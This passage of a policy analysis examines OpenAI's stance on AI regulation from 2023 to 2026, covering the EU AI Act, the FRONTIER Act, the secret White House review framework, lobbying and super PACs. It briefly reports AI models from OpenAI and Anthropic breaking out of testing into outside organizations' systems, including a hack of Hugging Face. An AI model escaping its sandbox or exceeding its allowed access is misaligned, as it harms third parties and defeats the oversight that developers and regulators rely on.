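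OpenAI's positions also conflict on persuasion. In 2022 it opposed a high-risk classification for systems whose text could falsely appear human. In May 2023 Altman named persuasion as a capability that might require a licence. These are different tests, since text can seem human without persuading anyone, but a model that can pass as a person is better placed to manipulate people. If persuasion was serious enough for a licence, OpenAI needed to explain why labelling such text would be enough in Europe.

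The white paper came eight months before the Senate testimony, so it can't show that OpenAI abandoned the licensing idea once it faced an actual law. Altman's complaints in London are more relevant because they came after the testimony. He had told senators in general terms that he wanted strong rules for future models, but in Europe he objected to specific rules that might soon apply to OpenAI's existing models. This is consistent with favoring regulation that placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, but someone who sincerely wanted narrow, strict rules could also have said both things.

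OpenAI's lobbying in Europe does not fit well with an attempt to shut out startups. OpenAI opposed a high-risk label on every general-purpose model, even though the label would probably have been harder on small developers than on OpenAI because compliance has fixed costs. OpenAI did stand to benefit if the strictest duties fell on companies that put a model to a high-risk use. A recruitment company that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would then have to meet those duties, even though OpenAI knew far more about the model. Lobbying to pass a burden to customers is closer to weakening regulation than to using it against competitors.

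### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of general-purpose developers in broad terms. Thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. The final version came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose developers, according to Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025). The third chapter, on safety and security, is for models with systemic risk.

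That month, in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign the Code if the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the version then under consideration. OpenAI wrote that the Code reflected principles the company had always followed. It also complained that regulation had too often taken the limelight in Europe, and said it was time to "flip the script" in favour of people building AI. The rest of the announcement was largely about data centres, education and startup funds.

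Signing the Code restricted OpenAI little, because the Code is a way to meet duties that developers have under the Act whether they sign or not. If OpenAI had refused, it would have had to prove its compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM and Microsoft also signed, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Google signed despite worrying that the Act and the Code might slow AI in Europe. OpenAI's signature is therefore better evidence that it had decided to work within the law than that it wanted strict rules. Signing was also useful outside Europe, since within weeks OpenAI was asking California to treat signatories as compliant with state law.

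Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament who had worked on the Act, said after Altman's 2023 tweet that voluntary codes were "not the European way". The EU eventually adopted a voluntary code, but it was backed by a binding law, unlike the testing scheme that OpenAI proposed to the White House in March 2025.

### The 2026 amendments

OpenAI was already asking the EU for simpler rules before the Code was finished. In its 2025 economic plan for Europe, it supported the AI Act but counted 100 EU laws and 270 regulators that dealt with technology, according to heise online's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls on EU to Review, Simplify AI Rules* reported OpenAI's warning that complicated rules could push investment to less democratic regions.

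The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the governments' final approval later that month. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

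In January 2026, during the negotiations, OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* called simplification efforts like the Omnibus "essential" and argued that any new law should meet a high bar. It welcomed more time for "local players" to comply. The delay would help European startups, but also larger businesses that use OpenAI's models for high-risk purposes, and so make those models easier to sell. It did less for OpenAI directly, because the rules for general-purpose models were already in effect. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the package also expanded the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. OpenAI endorsed the Omnibus agenda in general terms and did not single out that change.

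OpenAI, which critics call an incumbent, complained to EU competition officials on 24 September 2025 of "difficulties" in "competing with entrenched companies". It also raised concerns about Google, Microsoft and Apple, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025). This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because OpenAI was a leader in chatbots but depended on other companies' cloud services and app stores. It could want protection from larger firms in one market while benefiting from barriers in another.

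### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now investigate a developer and fine it up to 3% of its annual sales. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, The Next Web reported that month. Developers don't need a licence to release a model under the Act, but taking a model off the market has much the same effect as revoking a licence.

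Two days before those powers began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) called for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules and cited cybersecurity as an example of how the company adapted to new risks. It did not mention that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI had disclosed the hack that month.

The hack became one of the first tests of the new powers. An Anthropic model had also got into three outside organizations during testing. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their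 models. One question was whether developers ran models in environments the models could not break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment.

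Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on either incident, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a gap that Altman's proposal might have covered, since he told Hawley that a model should meet safety standards before training.

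After the same hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in development. It could still argue, without contradicting itself, that the EU's existing law doesn't cover such models. But if it relies on the research exemption to defeat an investigation, then to be consistent it should support closing that gap in Europe too.

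## What does OpenAI ask of Washington in 2026, and how close is it to a licence?

In June 2026, about a year after Altman told senators that prior government approval would be disastrous, OpenAI asked Congress to require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluators would have no power to stop a release, so the proposal was not for a licence. By September the company was urging Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before adjourning, and it supported part of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Meanwhile, the White House had persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model, though there was no licensing law.

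### The June blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law on the most serious risks of frontier models. These include help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, models that escape human control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt nationally the requirements shared by three state laws it had come to support, in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would publish safety frameworks, assess severe risks, secure their model weights, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability, although in March 2025 it had asked for protection from some liability in return for voluntary testing.

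The plan goes furthest beyond the state laws in the role it gives to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests models by agreement with developers. OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computers. A compulsory evaluation would then work like this:

1. Congress waits until CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI suggested no date.
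2. The developer of one of the most capable models submits it to CAISI before public release.
3. CAISI tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommends changes.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its own response.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, the developer can release the model without penalty.

A developer could therefore release a model that CAISI had found dangerous, as long as it published the finding. That would be risky for the developer, since customers and courts could read the finding too. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Her commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, takes its title from the blueprint, reviews it provision by provision, and describes the proposed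 evaluator as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement".

Khan also objects to the deadline, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's worry is reasonable too, since an agency with no deadline could block a model by never finishing its tests. An extension with a firm end date would address both concerns.

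Separately, CAISI-certified organizations would periodically assess developers above certain capability thresholds. The assessors would examine security, powerful models used only internally, and progress towards recursive self-improvement. These assessments would cover dangerous models that are never released, which the pre-release evaluation would miss.

Once the federal framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate matters such as child protection, electricity and AI education.

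### What changed between June and September

The Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI disclosed in July, came between the two documents. The reporting duty in the June blueprint covered incidents involving deployed models, so it would probably not have applied to models that had escaped from a test.

On 9 September Lehane asked for a wider one. If a model in development or testing got past another organization's security without authorization and reached its protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. He also wanted the law to make developers monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent.

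Lehane's best-known request that day was for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. The June evaluation was already mandatory and applied to models according to their capabilities. The bigger change was in urgency, since in June OpenAI had wanted CAISI to take on new responsibilities gradually, while in September Lehane wanted Congress to pass a law before it adjourned, even an imperfect one. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices that day to ask for quick action, according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*.

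In June OpenAI had written only that democratic governments, informed by CAISI, should make decisions about the pace of AI. Lehane went further here too. He wanted governments to set common standards for when development should slow or stop, even if that held back capabilities. He did not say who could order a developer to stop.

To explain the urgency, Lehane cited the abilities of OpenAI's Astra model, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that called for "extreme caution". He did not recount the Hugging Face hack, but it very likely influenced him, because the notification duty he proposed closely fits that hack.

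The September statement did not mention preemption, but Lehane pointed readers to the June blueprint as the route to a federal law. OpenAI had therefore probably not dropped the request.

### The FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They drew it from their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

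| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
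| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed organization |

This threshold is based on compute, with financial tests added, whereas OpenAI prefers one based on capability. Officials could raise the limits but not lower them, so they could not extend the rules to cover a dangerous model that needed less computing. The revenue test leaves another gap, because a laboratory that spent billions on research before selling anything would have only the lightest duties.

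Under the bill, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without registering, which means filing a statement and paying a fee. Like a licence, registration would be a condition of operating, but the bill gives officials no power to reject a company because its models are dangerous. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. A company that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a firm in this tier.

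The bill would create a licence for the organizations that check AI developers, not for the developers themselves. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue it to applicants that are independent of the AI industry and have adequate methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if an organization's methods became obsolete or, in most cases, if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards.

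These organizations would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Their assessment would be harder to pass than the yearly audit, which a developer can pass by following its own framework.

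An organization would report at least every six months. If it recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organization would then give an opinion on whether it was adequate. A negative opinion would not automatically keep a model off the market. But if the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

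The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. A company that disobeyed an order would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

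The power covers development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to a model still in testing. It would work less well on open-weight models, because an order would bind only the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer.

**Preemption.** The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this provision targets. The bill also appears to bar states from requiring developers to get approval before release on these grounds, which would rule out a state licence. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

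The bill delays many of the federal duties but sets no later date for preemption, which would presumably begin when the bill became law. Large developers would have at least a year before they needed a framework, an auditor or a registration. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. States might therefore be unable to enforce their reporting rules for several months before the federal replacement was running.

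### What OpenAI supports, and where the bill stands

OpenAI has endorsed only part of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that Lehane had told lawmakers at a Washington roundtable that the company supported "parts of" it, and identified independent audits as one of them. CBS News described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. Altman had asked senators for independent audits in 2023, but this may have been the first time the company backed such a mandate in an actual bill.

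In July, Lehane had called the work of Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. Neither statement commits OpenAI to supporting the emergency orders. A clear position on the orders would be more informative than OpenAI's support for audits, because an official could use the orders to take OpenAI's own product off the market.

In a statement supporting the bill, published by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now cited the hack as one reason he wants federal standards soon. He also credited the bill's sponsors with listening to civil society groups.

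The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's legislative database entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of 9 September. The bill had apparently not advanced by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

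### Approval without a licensing law

While Congress considered these proposals, the Trump administration began reviewing models itself. The president signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, though one passage in Khan's commentary implies 1 June. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, then design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the government would have up to 30 days to assess a model before release.

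OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). At that point the arrangement looked much like the voluntary testing the company had proposed in 2025.

The administration soon made refusal look risky. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Adam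 Conner sets out this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

It is less clear whether officials approved GPT-5.6's first users one by one. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it only told officials who the partners were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk intelligence company, says the government vetted the partners.

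OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it, saying that it should not become the "long-term default". In July Lehane complained of "an undefined federal process" and asked for consistent, repeatable tests. These objections may be consistent with Altman's position in 2023, because he wanted a licence based on known standards, and GPT-5.6 needed approval under standards that nobody outside the process could see.

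On the day of the limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created involuntary licensing in practice. According to the post, even the administration did not seem to know what a company would have to do to satisfy it. The order disclaims any mandatory licence, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress. A developer could probably challenge a formal permit requirement in court, but an informal request is harder to challenge, especially if the company agrees to it.

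In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner again called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The phrase fits GPT-5.6's release fairly well. OpenAI waited for the government before releasing the model broadly, and Anthropic's experience had just shown what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The system lacks the protections a licensing law would normally include, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

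The administration finished its framework in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in October. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it.

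This part of the 2026 story looks most like entrenchment, because the leading companies could prepare for criteria that newcomers had not seen. In July Lehane wrote that OpenAI was among several companies and groups helping to shape the framework, so it had some influence over the rules as well as early knowledge of them. But there is no sign that OpenAI asked for secrecy, and the process had delayed its own model by about two weeks.

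Conner is more worried about favouritism by politicians than about capture by companies. He warns that a president could hold back one developer's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* likewise calls for legislation, because a later administration could easily undo an executive measure.

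The FRONTIER Act would partly meet these concerns. It would make emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on those grounds. But officials could still cite a lesser risk or ask a company to wait.

### How 2026 compares with 2023

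The table sets what Altman and OpenAI proposed in 2023 beside the company's 2026 requests and the House bill.

| | Altman and OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | A new licensing agency, in Altman's spoken answers | A stronger CAISI | A new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department |
| Permission before release | Yes, above a threshold | No | No |
| Tests | A model must pass tests for dangerous capabilities | CAISI tests the model, which does not have to pass | Developers assess their own models; licensed organizations judge the safeguards of the largest |
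| Audits | Independent experts check the model against standards | Yearly compliance audits and periodic technical assessments | Yearly compliance audits, plus assessments of the largest developers at least every six months |
| Revocation | The agency can withdraw a licence | No such power proposed | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model temporarily |
| Exemptions | Lighter rules for startups and open-source projects | Rules only for a handful of leading laboratories | Duties that increase with revenue and spending |
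| Preemption | No position | State laws on the same frontier risks | State rules for developers on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

OpenAI's 2026 requests do not amount to a licence. They keep the tests and audits from Altman's 2023 plan but drop the permission requirement that would have given a failed test consequences. They still go much further towards regulation than OpenAI's 2025 position, because developers could no longer decline the tests.

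Under the blueprint's closest proposal to a licence, federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone "a recognized safety evaluation", so a developer would need one to sell to them. As worded, the proposal requires a system only to undergo the evaluation, not to pass it, and the developer could sell to everyone else without one.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would let the government withdraw a model, as a licence does, but without requiring developers to get permission first. That is better for newcomers, who would not have to wait, but it works only if somebody notices the danger in time.

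Anthropic asked for more than OpenAI did. Eight days after the blueprint, it proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse a release, according to Khan.

### The renewed accusation

Critics have revived the 2023 accusation in a new form. The Next Web argues that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list. If the same duties became federal law, it says, they would be "a compliance floor that a large company steps over", while a smaller company would have to build a department to meet them. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier tier. She says the effect depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, and the blueprint leaves both open.

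Lehane replied in September that the rules should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and should not entrench incumbents. The blueprint also contains a promise not to lock "today's industry structure into law". Khan answers that OpenAI asserted this protection without designing it.

The FRONTIER Act does contain a design, and its numbers support Lehane's position. A company that had just entered the large tier would have spent an average of about $333 million a year on AI. If compliance cost $20 million a year, as in the earlier example, that would be 6% of the company's AI spending. For a company that had just entered the very large tier, it would be 0.6%. A 6% burden is noticeable but unlikely to stop a company that can raise $1 billion. Most startups would have no duties under the Act.

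The bill also treats open-weight developers better than a revocable licence would. Releasing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, which requires a published report, and a developer can write that report before giving up control of the copies. Lehane said that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and noted that OpenAI had signed a letter supporting open models. Khan, by contrast, argues that the blueprint's incident reporting would in practice exempt open models, because developers cannot observe what happens to weights they have released.

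Her main criticism is about timing. She finds that OpenAI specified preemption in far more detail than the measurements the rest of the plan depends on. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint never defines "severe risk". Congress could cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests. OpenAI did write that preemption should come with a comprehensive framework "in place", but Congress could enact a framework long before anyone can apply it. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties have begun.

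Khan's precedent suggests that the definitions could be slow to write. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month after her commentary, does define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. Its definition of an incident includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack.

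Khan raises a separate concern about competition. OpenAI asked for legal certainty that developers could share safety information, which she reads as a request for protection from antitrust law. Sharing warnings about an attack is fairly harmless, but companies could use the same protection to coordinate when they release models or what they consider too dangerous. That could weaken competition among the leading developers even if startups had no compliance costs.

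Khan's most persuasive point is that the leading developers' own methods could become the standard. CAISI would work with developers on its methods for measuring recursive self-improvement and would rely partly on measurements they supplied, though it can hardly avoid consulting them. She proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decision itself. She also suggests that government staff could do the assessments, since there are only about five frontier developers to check, instead of certifying private firms that the developers would pay.

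## Where did the money go, and what did rival firms want?

Spending on lobbyists, campaign donations and legal action may be better evidence of what OpenAI and its leaders want than the company's requests to Congress, which cost it very little. OpenAI spent about $7 million on federal lobbying between 2023 and mid-2026. Its president and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee that campaigns for light regulation of AI.

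### Federal lobbying

OpenAI began lobbying the federal government in 2023, the year of Altman's first testimony, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 |
| 2024 | $1.7 million |
| 2025 | Just under $3 million |
| January to June 2026 | About $2.2 million |

The 2025 total comes from Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, as summarized in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. The 2026 figure adds $1 million in the first quarter, from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), to $1.2 million in the second, from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The Center for AI Policy gives a higher figure for 2023, $380,000, apparently because it counts outside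 lobbying firms.

These are small sums by the industry's standards. In 2025, Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying, Google's parent company Alphabet $13.1 million and Microsoft $9.36 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. But all three also lobby on many issues besides AI. Anthropic, whose business is much more like OpenAI's, spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

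The filings give less detail about what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, but names no bills. The company lobbied both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws that December, but the report does not show whether OpenAI's lobbyists had discussed it. OpenAI's filing for the first quarter of 2026 listed similar topics, according to Axios.

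OpenAI spent the least on federal lobbying in the year it called for licensing, so it doesn't seem to have run an expensive campaign for it. But Altman could meet senators himself, and probably achieved more that way than the lobbyists could. The federal totals also exclude lobbying in the states, where OpenAI had the most influence on actual laws.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network built around a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it started in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

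The largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. NOTUS (2026) also names the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

Outsiders can't verify everything the network says it has raised. The $125 million it claimed for the second half of 2025 included money from affiliated nonprofits, which do not have to name their donors. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that election filings for the super PAC and its affiliated groups showed $50.8 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice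 that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports both figures. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

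The network claimed earlier primary victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, according to Fox News. It did worse in November. The most it spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". That was nearly half of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election. Most of the rest went to safe seats, so its number of wins is a poor measure of how well it did. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that super PACs can report high success rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

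AI super PACs on both sides had become cautious by then. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races, and linked this to public anger over data centres and jobs. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI's leaders want strict rules to keep out competitors. In 2023 Andreessen warned that big AI companies might use safety rules to form a protected cartel. Two years later he and OpenAI's president, Brockman, were both funding Leading the Future's campaign against such rules. Brockman had also signed the May 2023 blog post that proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects. He may still have supported that proposal, but he funded politicians who favoured light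 regulation.

### Is it OpenAI's committee?

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) says that the company has never given money to a super PAC or a candidate, and that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. OpenAI also says that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies and people who together gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. If the listing means that the company itself donated, it conflicts with OpenAI's statement.

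Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* suggests that the separation is less complete. Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the network. Transformer reports that people in AI policy believe he also chose Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated nonprofit Build American AI, texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say".

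Leading the Future replied that its two leaders made all the decisions and that OpenAI had never funded it or its affiliates. OpenAI said Lehane was not currently involved. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. That would make his messages careless, but it wouldn't fully explain why he described a company that provided funding and had a say.

The network has since moved closer to OpenAI's positions. In 2025 it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2026 Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 after OpenAI had done so, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the bill's sponsor, Bores. Another group backed by Andreessen and Horowitz's firm opposed both bills. OpenAI may have influenced the network, or the network may only have responded to the same political conditions as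 OpenAI.

OpenAI's employees also put some pressure on the company. They complained to Lehane at a tense meeting in May, and in July some of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival committee, the Guardrails Alliance. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in a June message that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction Leading the Future had become. He and his wife did not make the second $25 million donation that the network had announced.

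### The subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin of Encode with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had sponsored SB 53 and filed a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit to stop OpenAI, which he co-founded, from restructuring into a more conventional company. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including The Midas Project, all of which had criticized the company.

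Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics and undermine SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). Encode denied receiving funding from Musk.

Kwon replied for OpenAI on X that October. He said Encode had quickly taken Musk's side without fully disclosing its own funding, so OpenAI had good reason to ask who was behind it. He added that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

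Kwon's explanation accounts fairly well for the questions about funding, since a court might want to know whether a litigant had secretly paid for a supporting brief. It accounts less well for the demand for messages about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to the restructuring. Even if OpenAI did not mean to intimidate anyone, a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand and may hesitate to oppose the company again. The episode is evidence that OpenAI was willing to be aggressive towards its critics. It is much weaker evidence about licensing, because Encode wanted more regulation of frontier developers, and a company that hoped to use strict rules against its rivals might have welcomed the help.

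### What the other companies wanted

If licensing helps large, established companies simply because they are large and established, all of them should have wanted it in 2023. They didn't.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner and investor, endorsed licences in September 2023. Google told the NTIA in June 2023 that it preferred existing regulators, with technical help from a body such as NIST, to a new "Department of AI". LeCun of Meta, whose best models were open-weight, called the push for regulation attempted capture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators in July 2023 that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. This is close to a licence if a government body decides which models pass.

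| Company | Its leading models in 2023 | Position in 2023 | Later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | Wanted licences | Called prior approval disastrous in 2025; wanted compulsory tests without a veto in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Closed, mostly OpenAI's | Wanted licences | Said in 2025 that pre-approval would slow innovation |
| Google | Closed | Preferred existing agencies | Objected to SB 1047; asked for preemption of state frontier rules |
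| Meta | Open-weight | Opposed restrictions on open models | Objected to SB 1047; called SB 53 a positive step after it became law |
| Anthropic | Closed | Wanted compulsory tests before release | Judged SB 1047 probably beneficial; endorsed SB 53; asked in 2026 for a government power to block releases |

Google and Meta were among the companies best able to afford a licence, so their opposition counts against the broadest version of the capture theory. IBM, another old and wealthy company, also opposed a licensing agency. Musk supported SB 1047 even though his company xAI was still well behind the leaders, and a challenger had more reason to fear the bill than OpenAI did.

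A narrower theory is that licences help companies with closed models compete against those that give their weights away. Meta's opposition and Anthropic's support fit this theory, but Google's position doesn't, since its best models were also closed. Google already faced antitrust cases over search and advertising, which may have given it other reasons to avoid a new regulator, but five or six companies are too few to tell which reasons mattered.

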